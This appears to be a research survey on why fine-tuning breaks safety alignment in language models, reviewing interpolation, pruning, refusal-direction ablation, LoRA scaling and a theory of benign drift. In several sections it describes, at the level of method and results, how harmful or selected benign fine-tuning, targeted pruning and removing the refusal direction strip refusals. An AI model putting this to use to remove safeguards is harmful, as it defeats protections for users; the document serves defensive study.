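AsFT adds a penalty of strength λ on C⊥ΔW, the part of the weight change ΔW that Yang and colleagues count as perpendicular to safety training. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to sort news articles by topic, using 1,000 examples, 10% of which were harmful. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave unsafe answers to 17.6% of harmful instructions. AsFT reduced this to 4.0%, and the model sorted news just as accurately.

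When they penalised movement along the alignment direction instead, the harmful score stayed high however strong the penalty was. They take this contrast as evidence that the perpendicular part of the movement causes the harm.

A simpler explanation is that penalising movement outside the alignment direction is almost the same as penalising the update's whole length. With a cosine of 0.00063, less than a millionth of a harmful update's squared length lies along the alignment direction. Penalising the rest would keep the model close to θ₀ and probably make it safer, even if the alignment direction had no special role. Penalising movement along the alignment direction would do nothing because there is almost none.

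To decide what to penalise, Yang and colleagues treat the alignment difference in each layer as a matrix and count a weight change as aligned if it lies in the span of the matrix's columns. If the columns of a square matrix are all independent, they span the entire space, so every change would count as aligned and the exact formula would penalise nothing. This can happen even when the matrix has low effective rank, because very small components still count towards the span.

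The method uses an approximation that takes less compute and reduces the penalty on each direction in proportion to how strongly safety training changed it. Directions that safety training barely changed get almost the full penalty, so the method is probably close to a limit on distance, with partial exemptions for a few directions.

Two of their other results are consistent with AsFT working by limiting how far the weights move. Accuracy falls when λ goes above 10, as it would if the weights could no longer move far enough for the model to learn the task. They also tested a version that uses harmful data to identify harmful directions and steers training away from them. Its harmful score averaged 9.0% across five dataset sizes, compared with 14.8% for ordinary fine-tuning and 3.2% for standard AsFT. Restricting almost all movement worked better than avoiding the identified directions, perhaps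 because training could still move the weights in other harmful directions.

To separate the effect of direction from that of distance, one would have to compare AsFT with an equally strong penalty on total length. Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison for a related method that repairs a model after harmful fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful examples until it refused nothing. They then projected the update onto the directions that safety training had changed most, which left 8% to 17% of its length. The model's refusal rate returned to 88% to 96%, about the same as before the harmful fine-tuning.

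The control shortened the original update to each matrix to the length of the projected update, without changing its direction. This raised refusals to between 48% and 78%. Shortening the update therefore accounts for much of the repair, but the projected update was still clearly less harmful than the original at equal length.

This supports a weaker version of Yang and colleagues' claim. Among short updates, those in directions that safety training used heavily may be safer than those in typical harmful directions. This advantage did not appear when Lee and colleagues repeated the test with two other kinds of harmful update. Shrinking the update worked as well as projecting it, and both restored refusals to between 92% and 98%.

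The control also gives a rough idea of how far the weights can move in the update's direction before the model becomes unsafe. The original update was about 9 units long, so the shrunken one was between about 0.7 and 1.6 units. At that length, the model still failed to refuse between 22% and 52% of harmful requests, though some of those replies may have been harmless.

### Removing selected weights and random ones

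Pruning is another way to compare targeted and random changes. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* that pruning a particular 3% of the weights destroyed safety, while pruning a random 3% did little.

The researchers scored each weight separately for its importance to safe responses and to ordinary tasks, then chose weights that mattered for safe responses but not for ordinary tasks.

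Both changes are long. Setting a weight to zero moves it by its full size, so if a typical weight has a size of 0.02, pruning 3% of 7 billion weights moves the model about 290 units. Random pruning is therefore another change longer than 251 units that leaves the model safe. The targeted change may be longer than the random one, even though both prune the same number of weights, because importance scores are usually higher for large weights.

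Selected pruning is a far less efficient way out of the safe region than harmful fine-tuning, which can remove refusals with an update of a few units. Pruning can only set weights to zero, whereas fine-tuning can move each weight up or down by whatever amount is most useful. Wei and colleagues also found that freezing the safety-critical weights didn't protect the model from harmful fine-tuning, so safety can depend on those weights and still fail through changes to others.

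Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison within the harmful updates. They split the change to each weight matrix into perpendicular components, which they call singular directions, and ranked them by size. When they removed the two largest from each matrix's update after short fine-tuning runs on four models, the models again refused between 76% and 100% of harmful requests. Removing two random directions instead never brought refusals above 26%.

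Distance can't explain this difference in harmfulness, although removing the largest components shortens the update much more than removing random ones does. In the runs on Llama-3.1-8B with 100 harmful examples, the top two components contained about 69% of the update's squared length, and removing them left 56% of its length. Lee and colleagues also projected the same type of update onto random subspaces, which left only 42% to 46% of its length. These shorter updates were more harmful, and the model refused between 2% and 22% of requests.

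The harm is sometimes less concentrated. When fine-tuning trained more of the weight matrices and made eight passes through the data, removing the top two components restored the refusal rate to only 34% on average.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

The refusal direction is a direction in a model's activations, not in its weights. A model tends to refuse when its activations have a large component along this direction. Lee and colleagues removed that component at every layer of aligned models, and refusal rates fell from between 92% and 99% to between 2% and 6%. Removing a random direction did not change them. One might therefore expect a harmful update to act mainly on the refusal direction.

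Yet harmful fine-tuning barely targets the refusal direction. Lee and colleagues found that the weight update acts only 2.1 to 2.5 times as strongly along this direction as along a random vector. In a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, a random vector captures on average 1/4,096 of an update's squared length. Even if the reported ratio is a ratio of lengths, which makes the share larger, the refusal direction would capture less than 0.2% of the squared length.

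A small overlap can still have a large effect if the model is very sensitive to it. The update could also prevent refusals without pushing activations along the refusal direction, by changing earlier steps so that the model no longer produces the refusal signal, or later steps so that the signal no longer leads to a refusal.

Attempts to restore the signal suggest that the damage isn't confined to the refusal direction. When Lee and colleagues added this direction back into the activations of the harmfully fine-tuned Llama model, the best setting raised refusals to only 37%, compared with 92% before fine-tuning. One setting for Qwen2.5-14B brought refusals back to 98%, but the model also refused 66% of plainly harmless requests.

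## On the line between an aligned and a harmfully fine-tuned checkpoint

When Chen and colleagues rescaled fine-tuning updates to the length of random noise, their curves skipped the stretch between the aligned checkpoint and the fine-tuned model. Interpolation covers this stretch. Researchers take the aligned checkpoint, θ₀, and the fine-tuned one, θ₁, and test models on the straight line between them:

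θ(α) = θ₀ + α(θ₁ − θ₀)

The model at α = 0 is the aligned one, and the model at α = 1 is the fine-tuned one. At α = 0.25, every weight has made a quarter of its total change. Each point on the line is a complete model with its own attack success rate. Values below 0 or above 1 extend the line beyond the two checkpoints. Here α is a fraction of the fine-tuning update, not a noise level. In the harmful run on Llama-3.1-8B, the update is about 9 units long, so the model at α = 0.1 is about 0.9 units from θ₀.

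The models in between may not work. If two networks start from different random weights, the line between their trained versions usually crosses a region of high loss. Starting from a well-trained model helps. In *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, Vlaar and Frankle (2021) found that when an image classifier was trained from pretrained weights, its loss fell steadily along the line from its initial weights to its final ones. Fine-tuning a language model also begins from pretrained weights and usually moves them only a little, so the models in between are likely to be fluent.

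### From the base model to the chat model

Peng and colleagues first interpolated between the Llama-2-7B base model and Llama-2-7B-chat. They used the same 80 AdvBench requests, 20 steps and keyword search as in their random-noise tests. The two models expect different input formats, so the researchers ran the test twice, once with the requests as plain text and once with the chat model's template, which includes its system prompt.

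In both formats, attack success is much lower at the chat end. But with the chat template, the base model scores below 100%, although it has had no safety training. It repeats the system prompt, and the keyword search wrongly counts the repeated text as a refusal, which makes the base end of the curve look safer than it is.

Near the chat model, the curve is flat when the chat template is used. This surprised Peng and colleagues, who had thought that any change to the aligned model's weights might make it less safe, since fine-tuning on a few examples can undo safety training. The flat stretch prompted them to test random directions as well.

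Safety training seems to have moved the weights well past the point where the model began refusing these requests, so undoing a little of that change doesn't make it comply again.

### A plane through three models

To see the effect of harmful fine-tuning, Peng and colleagues trained two models from Llama-2-7B-chat, updating all the weights. They trained one on 100 harmful examples for five epochs, or passes through the data. They trained the other for ten epochs on the same 100 harmful examples mixed with 100 examples of safe responses from an existing collection.

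Any three points that are not on one line define a plane, so the aligned model and its two fine-tuned versions all lie exactly on the one they drew. The first axis, d₁, is the arrow from the aligned model to the harmful one. If m is the arrow to the model trained on mixed data, the second axis is the part of m at right angles to d₁:

d₂ = m − (m·d₁ / ‖d₁‖²) d₁

They then rescale d₂ to the length of d₁, so that one unit is the same distance along both axes of the plot, and measure attack success at θ₀ + αd₁ + βd₂ over a grid of α and β values.

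Moving along the harmful axis quickly leads out of the area of low attack success, while the model trained on mixed data is still inside it. They did the same training runs with Vicuna. These are the attack success rates of the models:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | 100 harmful examples | 100 harmful and 100 safe examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.2% | 95.4% | 0.2% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 2.5% | 96.7% | 1.3% |

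The first two columns of rates use all 520 AdvBench requests. On the 80 requests used for the plots, both harmful models complied every time. For the mixed data, Peng and colleagues list one rate per model but don't make clear which set of requests they used. Llama's 0.2% must come from the full set, because one request in 80 would be 1.25%. Vicuna's 1.3% could come from either set. Vicuna's rate before fine-tuning was 2.5% on the full set and 5.0% on the smaller one, so fine-tuning on the mixed data made it slightly safer in either case.

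The run with mixed data was also longer, with 2,000 examples, counting repeats, compared with 500 in the harmful run. More training therefore doesn't necessarily take a model out of the safe region, even when half of the examples are harmful.

Peng and colleagues explain that the safe examples keep the model within the safety basin, but this may only restate that the model still refuses. A fuller explanation is probably that harmful examples make compliant opening tokens more likely while safe examples make a refusal more likely, so much of the weight change they would otherwise cause may cancel out. The model could also have memorised answers to the 100 harmful training requests while continuing to refuse others. Asking it those 100 requests would test this.

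Safe examples don't always work so well. Yang and colleagues tested an existing method that adds safety-focused examples to the training data, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and the news-sorting task. The figures are the share of unseen harmful instructions that the model answered unsafely:

| Harmful share of the training data | Ordinary fine-tuning | With safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16.4% | 15.6% |
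| 10% | 17.6% | 16.8% |
| 15% | 24.4% | 25.6% |
| 20% | 46.8% | 21.2% |

The safety examples made a clear difference only when 20% of the data was harmful. Peng and colleagues used one safe example for every harmful one, and the benefit may depend on that proportion. Yang and colleagues also trained only a small set of added weights and had another model judge the replies.

### Plotting the training path

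Peng and colleagues also wanted to show how the model got from one end of the line to the other. They saved the weights after each epoch of the harmful run and projected them onto the direction from the aligned model to the final one. The position of a saved checkpoint θₜ is

αₜ = (θₜ − θ₀)·(θ₁ − θ₀) / ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖²

On the plot, each epoch moves the model further from its starting point, and it finally leaves the area of low attack success.

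Random axes can't show the training path because it is nearly at right angles to a random direction. In 7 billion dimensions, a checkpoint 9 units from θ₀ typically moves only about 0.0001 units along a random axis. The random plots extend hundreds of units, half the length of the model's weight vector, so the checkpoints from every epoch would appear as a single dot.

A common alternative is principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the saved checkpoints differ most. Peng and colleagues rejected it because existing software would need too much computation for a table with 7 billion columns. This obstacle is avoidable, since the calculation needs only the dot products between pairs of checkpoints, and five epochs produce few pairs.

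By the formula above, the choice of direction always puts the starting model at 0 and the final model at 1, so only the positions of the epochs in between are informative.

The checkpoints from those epochs may also lie off the plane. Suppose the final update is 9 units long and the first epoch moves the model 3 units, at 60 degrees to the final direction. If the sideways movement is at right angles to the plane, the dot appears 1.5 units along the line, and the real checkpoint is 2.6 units from it. The colour under the dot gives the attack success rate of the model at the dot, not of the saved checkpoint.

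A random movement of 2.6 units would hardly matter, but this one would come from training. In the harmful run on Llama-3.1-8B, an update of about 3 units removed most refusals. A checkpoint could therefore be unsafe even if its dot lies in a safe area. Testing the saved checkpoints directly would show whether any of them are unsafe.

### Going past the safe end

A line can also run from a model without safety training to one with it. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied such lines in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, mainly with a small transformer and an artificial language. Each input combines a task with something to apply it to, imitating the way "design" is harmless with "cycle" but not with "bomb". Safety training teaches the model to answer unsafe inputs with a special empty token, which stands in for a refusal.

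They trained the model to follow instructions and then made it safer with supervised training on refusals, direct preference optimisation, or unlearning, which trains the model away from unsafe outputs. They then tested ten values of α from 0 to 1.5, where 0 is the instruction-following model and 1 is the safety-trained one.

With supervised training, continuing past α = 1, further in the direction of safety training, made the model more resistant to jailbreaks, with little loss of accuracy on safe inputs. The other two methods didn't show this improvement, although there was room to improve, since one type of jailbreak succeeded 97.2% of the time against a model trained with direct preference optimisation.

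Jain and colleagues also interpolated between models that had received different kinds of safety training. Jailbreak success fell gradually along the line from the supervised model to the unlearned one, while the interpolated models stayed accurate on safe inputs. However, both the jailbreaks and the model were artificial.

The weight change from safety training strongly changed the model's activations for unsafe inputs but barely changed them for safe ones. This explains how moving along the line can change refusals without affecting much else. After safety training, a single direction accounted for about 62% of the variation in activations for unsafe inputs, compared with 12% for safe inputs, and it became more dominant as α increased.

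They checked part of this on real models, including the line from Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-7B-chat that Peng and colleagues used. They measured how far apart the activations for safe and unsafe instructions were at 16 values of α between 0 and 1.5, and the separation grew along the line. This test measured activations rather than refusals, and the line reflects chat training as well as safety training.

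### Internal signals on the way to a harmful model

In *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran a comparable test of internal signals for harmful fine-tuning. They interpolated between Llama-3-8B-Instruct and fine-tuned versions of it, with α from −0.2 to 1.2, and examined one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, instead of counting refusals. They chose the head whose activations best distinguished safe from unsafe responses in the original model, and calculated its safety direction as the average difference between its activations for the two kinds of response.

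They used KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to compare the direction that separated safe from unsafe responses in the original and changed models. The divergence stayed below 0.00001 for all the kinds of fine-tuning they tested, so by this measure the direction hardly changed. Yet the model's behaviour did change, with the fine-tuned models at the ends of these lines answering between 38% and 49% of AdvBench requests.

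The figure of 0.00001 is hard to judge without a comparison, such as the divergence between two unrelated heads. The test also followed only one of the model's 1,024 attention heads. But a second experiment supports the idea that the signal remains usable. Zhu and colleagues took safety directions from 24 heads of the original model and added them to the activations of the same heads in a harmfully fine-tuned one. Attack success on AdvBench fell from 49.2% to 0.2%.

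This worked much better than adding back a single refusal direction, which raised refusals to only 37% in Lee and colleagues' harmfully fine-tuned Llama model. Using a separate direction for each of many heads may explain the difference, though the fine-tuned models also differed. Both results fit the earlier finding that a model can still largely recognize harmful requests after harmful fine-tuning.

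### Turning an adapter up and down

Many people fine-tune models with an adapter, a small set of added weights, and leave the original weights unchanged. In the most common kind, called LoRA, the new version of a weight matrix W₀ is

W = W₀ + sBA

where B and A are two thin matrices learned in training and s is a scale factor. Changing s after training moves the model along a straight line. At s = 0 it is the original model, and at the value of s used in training it is the fine-tuned one. Anyone who has the adapter can therefore interpolate by changing one number.

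But the settings that studies report can't be compared directly. In standard LoRA, s is the reported scaling factor divided by the adapter's rank, the number of independent directions it can use in each matrix. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a study of emergent misalignment, uses a factor of 256 with a rank of 1 and a factor of 64 with a rank of 32. By the standard formula, s would be 256 in the first case and 2 in the second. The length of the weight change also depends on how large B and A become during training.

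*C-ΔΘ* (2026) trains two adapters and subtracts one from the other to get a refusal direction, which it compares with its own method. It scales the direction until the model refuses harmful requests at about a target rate. A target well between 0% and 100% would be difficult to reach if refusals switched on all at once. Moving along a refusal direction can also change more than safety. The scaled direction made the model refuse harmless requests, nearly always more often than the paper's own method did at a similar rate of refusing harmful ones.

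In image generators, *Customization under Fire* (2026) found that the effect of a poisoned adapter closely followed its scale factor.

The most informative test of a harmful update in a language model is a control by Lee and colleagues, who shortened the update to Llama-3.1-8B to between 8% and 17% of its length. This restored many of the refusals, but not all. They shortened each weight matrix's update by a different factor, so the resulting models lie close to the straight line between the two checkpoints but not exactly on it.

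The refusal rate therefore takes intermediate values in this model, and much of the drop happens early. With a threshold of 10%, the safe region probably ends within the first sixth of the line. By α = 1, harmful fine-tuning had moved the model several times the distance needed to leave the safe region, so the full length of a harmful update is a poor estimate of the exit distance, which can be much shorter.

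### Why the curve can look like a step

A sharp step in the curve can appear even when the model's probabilities change smoothly with α. As with random noise, a request counts as refused until compliance becomes the more likely reply. If many requests cross that threshold at similar values of α, the curve looks like a step.

On the line from Llama-2-7B to its chat version, the attack success rate is flat near the chat model, while the separation between activations for safe and unsafe instructions keeps growing, even past the chat model. The step in attack success may therefore come partly from how responses are scored. Plotting the probability of a refusal alongside the attack success rate would show how much.

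Image classifiers can also produce flat stretches for reasons largely unrelated to the task's difficulty. *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studied lines from small random weights to a trained network. At a fraction α of the way along the line, the weights in each of the network's r layers have grown to about α of their final size. The signal is multiplied by the weights in every layer, so it grows roughly as αʳ, while the biases, constants added to the output, grow as α. Halfway along the line in a ten-layer network, the biases have reached half their final size but the signal is only about 0.1% of its final strength. The biases therefore dominate, and the network gives the same answer to every image until late on the line.

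This mechanism probably doesn't apply to brief fine-tuning, which starts from large, trained weights. But it shows that a plateau can come from how moving the weights along a straight line affects a layered network.

### What a line reveals about training

Interpolation can show that a short path out of the safe region exists. If attack success first passes the threshold at α*, the exit distance in that direction is α*‖θ₁ − θ₀‖, and the shortest exit in any direction can't be longer. How accurate this distance is depends on the spacing of the test points. With 20 steps between the checkpoints, each step is 5% of the update, and the model could leave the safe region and return between two test points.

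The line doesn't show which path training took. *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2021) found that loss also tends to fall steadily along lines to a trained network from arbitrary starting points other than its own. Vlaar and Frankle saw the same in a small handwritten-digit classifier. Loss can therefore change smoothly along the line between two models even if neither was trained from the other.

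To follow the path, researchers need many saved checkpoints. *An Emergent Mirage* saves one every five training steps, much more often than once per epoch.

The shape of the loss curve along a line is also a poor guide to the quality of the model at its end. When Vlaar and Frankle used stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the curve had a plateau and the classifier was less accurate. A particular fixed learning rate also produced a plateau, but with a more accurate classifier. Individual blocks of layers behaved differently from the whole network, so a smooth curve for the full update could hide opposing effects in different layers.

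Finding one direction that makes a model harmful does not mean it is the only one. Harmful fine-tuning still succeeded when Lee and colleagues froze more than half of a model's layers, so the weights must have moved in a different direction. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) found no subspace of the weights or activations that captured safety behaviour and nothing else. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the direction of one harmful update as the model's safety direction.

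Models at the same distance in other directions can behave differently. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) showed this with image classifiers. They took pairs of trained networks, reordered the neurons of one to match the other, and moved the first 10% of the way towards the second. In the widest networks in their main comparison, this raised accuracy by an average of 0.18 percentage points, while moving the same distance in a random direction lowered it by 0.002 points. When they moved up to five times the full distance between the networks in a random direction, accuracy stayed nearly constant at first and then dropped sharply, much as refusals do under noise.

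They also tried a more demanding control, in which they kept the size of each weight's change but reversed its sign with a probability of one half. The average gain disappeared, and accuracy fell by 0.08 points. The same control would be useful for a harmful update. If the model still refused harmful requests after researchers randomly reversed the signs, neither the length of the update nor the choice of weights could explain the harm, which would have to come from how the individual changes combine.

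## How benign fine-tuning drifts into sensitive directions

Harmful fine-tuning leaves the safe region because its examples reward compliance with harmful requests. Maths problems don't reward such compliance, but fine-tuning on them can still move a model in directions that affect its refusals. This can happen even if refusals depend on only a few of the model's 7 billion directions, which random noise misses.

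Fine-tuning on benign data often makes an aligned model less safe. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 ordinary instructions and answers from Alpaca. Attack success on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of harmful requests, rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. Each run took only about 25 steps. Extra safety training beforehand didn't help much. Two versions of Llama that had received it answered none of the harmful requests before the fine-tuning, but answered 59.6% and 85.7% of them afterward.

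The training method matters a lot, though. When Guo and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on 100 examples instead of training all the weights, attack success ended between 0.1% and 24.5%. Training all the weights also hurt Llama's general performance, lowering its MMLU score from 68.6% to 55.0%, while Qwen's score fell by less than five points.

So benign fine-tuning can't be equivalent to a random weight change. One difference is that researchers add noise once, whereas each training step depends on the weights the previous steps produced. Springer and colleagues base their explanation on this difference.

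### The Alignment Instability Condition

They accept the first half of the tempting argument, that an unrelated task's gradient initially points away from the sensitive directions. But they argue that the path then bends towards them. Let g be the gradient of the new task's loss at θ₀ and H its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. F is the Fisher matrix for safe responses, and P keeps only the part of a weight change that lies in the k directions where F is sharpest. The Alignment Instability Condition has three premises:

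- Low-rank sensitivity: each of the k directions has a curvature of at least λ, and the curvatures of all the other directions add up to at most a small number ε.
- Initial orthogonality: ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε, so the first step barely moves the model in the sensitive directions.
- Curvature coupling: ‖F^½ P H g‖ ≥ γ, so the path accelerates into the sensitive directions.

The last premise concerns Hg, which describes how the gradient changes as the model moves along it. Suppose a model is learning to summarise dialogues, and its first improvements come from changing weights unrelated to refusals. After that, the quickest way to improve further may involve changing weights that refusals also depend on. The gradient at the starting point doesn't show this, because it describes only the slope there.

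### From a bend to the fourth power

Springer and colleagues treat training as a smooth path made of many tiny steps. Time t is then the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. For short times, the model's movement is

θ(t) − θ₀ ≈ −t g + ½t² H g

The first term is movement at the initial velocity, and the second comes from acceleration, as in the formula for a falling stone. If g has no part in the sensitive directions, only the second term moves the model along them, so the drift grows as t². The loss of safety is half the curvature times the square of the drift. Since γ already includes the curvature, this gives

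loss of safety ≈ ½ (½γt²)² = γ²t⁴/8

Training for twice as long should therefore do 16 times as much damage. (Springer and colleagues write the result as proportional to λγ²t⁴, but the extra λ belongs there only if γ measures the acceleration without weighting it by curvature.)

In harmful fine-tuning, the gradient overlaps with the sensitive directions from the first step. If the overlap has size c, the weights drift by ct along these directions after training time t, and the loss grows as ½λc²t². Doubling the training time therefore quadruples the damage.

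A model with two weights, x and z, shows how benign and harmful fine-tuning differ. Both weights start at zero. x is harmless, while z is sensitive, with a safety loss of 50z² and therefore a curvature of 100. The benign task has the loss −x − 0.2xz. Its gradient at the start is (−1, 0), so training initially changes only x. But the slope in z is −0.2x, so as x grows, training starts to push z upwards too. The harmful task has the loss −x − 0.1z, which pushes z upwards at a constant rate from the start.

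| Time | Benign task: z | Benign task: safety loss | Harmful task: z | Harmful task: safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.405 | 8.2 | 0.20 | 2.0 |

The benign task does less damage at first and then catches up quickly, so someone who checked safety early on would see almost nothing wrong. The two tasks are equally damaging at time 1 only because of the numbers used here. Real harmful data would probably have a much larger initial overlap.

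The paper's mathematics supports a weaker claim than that degradation is "structurally inevitable." Even if all three premises hold, the guaranteed drift is ½γt² − εt, which is positive only once t exceeds about 2ε/γ. The approximation also has to stay accurate for that long.

The proof of the t⁴ law also has a gap. The quadratic formula for safety loss leaves an error that can grow as t³, which is larger than t⁴ for small t. The gap can be partly repaired because Springer and colleagues measure safety loss as a KL divergence, which can't be negative, so the t³ term must vanish if the initial direction has exactly zero curvature. But other terms proportional to t⁴ remain, and they could add to the effect of the drift or cancel it.

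The sensitive directions can also rotate as the weights change. Springer and colleagues show in an appendix that the result still holds if the coupling is strong enough to outweigh the rotation. This extra condition is needed because the correction for rotation grows as t², as fast as the drift itself.

### What the overlap score measures

To test the theory, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets. Another language model then rated the replies to 520 AdvBench requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). These are the average ratings:

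| Training data | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, all weights | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 random maths problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 selected Alpaca examples | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
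| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Explicitly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Only the first three datasets are benign in the everyday sense. Earlier researchers had selected the 100 Alpaca examples in the fifth row because their gradients made them likely to break safety, and the two advice datasets teach the model to give bad advice. Even so, school maths made Qwen almost as harmful as the bad advice did, though it hardly affected Llama. Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but two of the Llama adapters scored 1.10, just below the original model.

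They then compared these ratings with an overlap score, which estimates how far each weight update reaches into the sensitive directions:

OS = (R ΔW)ᵀ F (R ΔW)

Here ΔW is the change to one weight matrix, written as a list, and R compresses it with the same random projection that Springer and colleagues used to estimate F. When they trained all the weights, the bad-advice datasets scored about the same as the explicitly harmful one, and the benign datasets scored clearly lower. The selected Alpaca examples raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70 but scored like the benign datasets. Springer and colleagues suggest that the compression may have added too much noise, or that Alpaca is too varied.

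The score is evidence that damaging updates overlap more with sensitive directions, but it doesn't show how that overlap develops. It is computed from the finished weight change, ΔW, which would look the same whether the overlap existed from the first step or built up later. The score also grows with the square of the update's length, so a longer update can score higher without pointing in a more sensitive direction. Springer and colleagues present the score as a way to assess a dataset's risk in advance, but ΔW is only available after fine-tuning.

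For LoRA adapters, the score didn't clearly track harmfulness. One proposed explanation is that LoRA adds strong new directions to the weight matrices, so a Fisher matrix calculated on the original model becomes a poor guide. Another is that LoRA may strengthen the curvature coupling. That alone wouldn't explain the failure, since any drift the coupling caused is already part of ΔW.

None of these experiments tests the t⁴ law. Springer and colleagues rated only finished models, so they have no curve of damage against time, and they didn't measure γ because they thought the second-order calculation would take too much compute. But a rough estimate should be feasible, because computing Hg takes only two gradients, one at θ₀ and one a short step away. The average squared dot product of Hg with the gradients of safe responses would measure how strongly Hg affects safety.

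Other researchers' experiments don't settle how harm changes with training time either. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites one study that found slightly less harm after five epochs than after one, and another that found harm tended to increase with more epochs. Most studies run each experiment once and rarely vary the learning rate or optimiser.

### Does the path start at right angles?

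Springer and colleagues don't report the initial overlap for any of their datasets, and it may not always be small. In an ordinary instruction dataset, the assistant answers every request straight away. Training on it makes refusals less likely, at least for the requests in the data. Since refusals depend heavily on a reply's opening tokens, some of this effect could carry over to harmful requests from the first training step.

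The optimiser could also make the update overlap with the sensitive directions. The theory assumes that the model moves directly against the gradient, but Adam and AdamW rescale each component of the step separately. The resulting step may not be perpendicular to the sensitive directions even if the gradient is.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring this drift in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*. They fine-tuned models on unsafe examples to obtain a "danger direction", then trained LoRA adapters on harmless data and measured at each step how far the weights had moved along that direction.

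When Qwen3-8B was trained on 5,000 examples from Dolly, another instruction dataset, its weights moved fastest in sensitive directions at the beginning. This movement went from 0 to 6.0 while a safety score fell only from 5.0 to 4.0. The movement then slowed, but the score dropped below 1.0. The weights also moved steadily in sensitive directions with Alpaca and in two Llama models.

If the drift came from acceleration alone, it should start slowly and speed up. The observed drift started fast and slowed down, which casts doubt on the premise of initial orthogonality. But the danger direction isn't an eigenvector of the Fisher matrix, and part of it may be unrelated to danger. Wang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on both the unsafe and the harmless data, so the two weight changes may share effects that this training has on any model.

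The results support the idea that safety can fail late and suddenly. When Qwen3-8B was trained on 50,000 Alpaca examples instead of 3,000, its final movement along one danger direction was about 1.5 times as large (12 compared with 8). Assuming a starting score of 5.0, the loss of safety was about 4.4 times as large. If the curvature were fixed, it would have been only 2.25 times as large (1.5 squared). This suggests that the safety landscape gets steeper along the way, but the test is rough because the safety score comes from a reward model and isn't a log-probability.

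Wang and colleagues also used gradients to rank the training examples by risk. For each example, they calculated a single training step and compared its overlap with the danger direction to its overlap with a safety direction. Qwen3-8B answered 71.3% of harmful requests after training on 1,000 high-risk Dolly examples and 2.6% after training on 1,000 low-risk ones. The direct overlap of a single step therefore predicts a lot about how safe the model will be after fine-tuning.

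But they deliberately calculated these gradients at points in weight space where safety was already sensitive to small changes. When they used a less sensitive point, the high-risk group's attack success rate fell to 38.4%. The overlap apparently depends on where the model is in weight space, much as Springer and colleagues argue, though it seems useful well before the model has drifted far.

Safety classifiers give a more extreme example. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three of them on 2,000 Alpaca examples. They measured how much of the change in activations, rather than weights, fell within 32 directions linked to the difference between harmful and benign prompts. For LlamaGuard-3, the part within those directions was 0.51 times as long as the whole change, compared with about 0.09 expected by chance. For Granite Guardian, the ratio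 was 0.77, and its refusal rate fell from 85% to 0%.

Neither change was close to perpendicular. However, the 32 directions also include those in which activations vary most, so any large change might show up there. Granite Guardian's replies to all 20 test prompts were off-topic or incoherent. It didn't start helping with harmful requests, and the training may simply have broken it.

### Is there a separate safety subspace?

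*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* casts doubt on a broader assumption behind many defences, that some directions matter for safety and not for much else. The researchers found the strongest directions in the weight difference between a base model and its aligned version, and did the same for models trained specifically on safe responses. Then they fine-tuned models on either maths or harmful examples and compared the updates with these directions.

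Updates from harmful fine-tuning overlapped with the supposed safety directions no more than updates from maths fine-tuning did. Keeping only the part of an update in those directions preserved more of its effect than keeping an equally large random part, whether the effect was better maths or more harm. The directions seem to strongly affect the model's behaviour in general, rather than safety specifically.

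They also tried training data in which 20% of the examples were harmful, to see whether they could remove the harmfulness and keep the maths ability. Harmfulness and maths accuracy fell together. When they kept half of the directions for a small Qwen2.5 model, the supposed safety directions gave 55% accuracy and a harmfulness score of 1.80, while random ones gave 52% and 1.68. The differences are small but show the same trade-off.

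Of all the pairs of updates, the maths and harmful updates overlapped most in the aligned models, while the maths and safety updates overlapped most in the safety-tuned models. This is odd because the harmful and safety updates change the same behaviour in opposite ways, so one would expect them to overlap most.

This doesn't directly refute low-rank sensitivity. The directions come from weight differences, which show where training moved the model, whereas Fisher eigenvectors show where a small movement would change its safe responses most. A few directions can be both extremely sensitive for safety and important for maths. But if safety and maths share these directions, initial orthogonality is much harder to believe, because useful training would move the model along them from the first step, without curvature having to redirect it.

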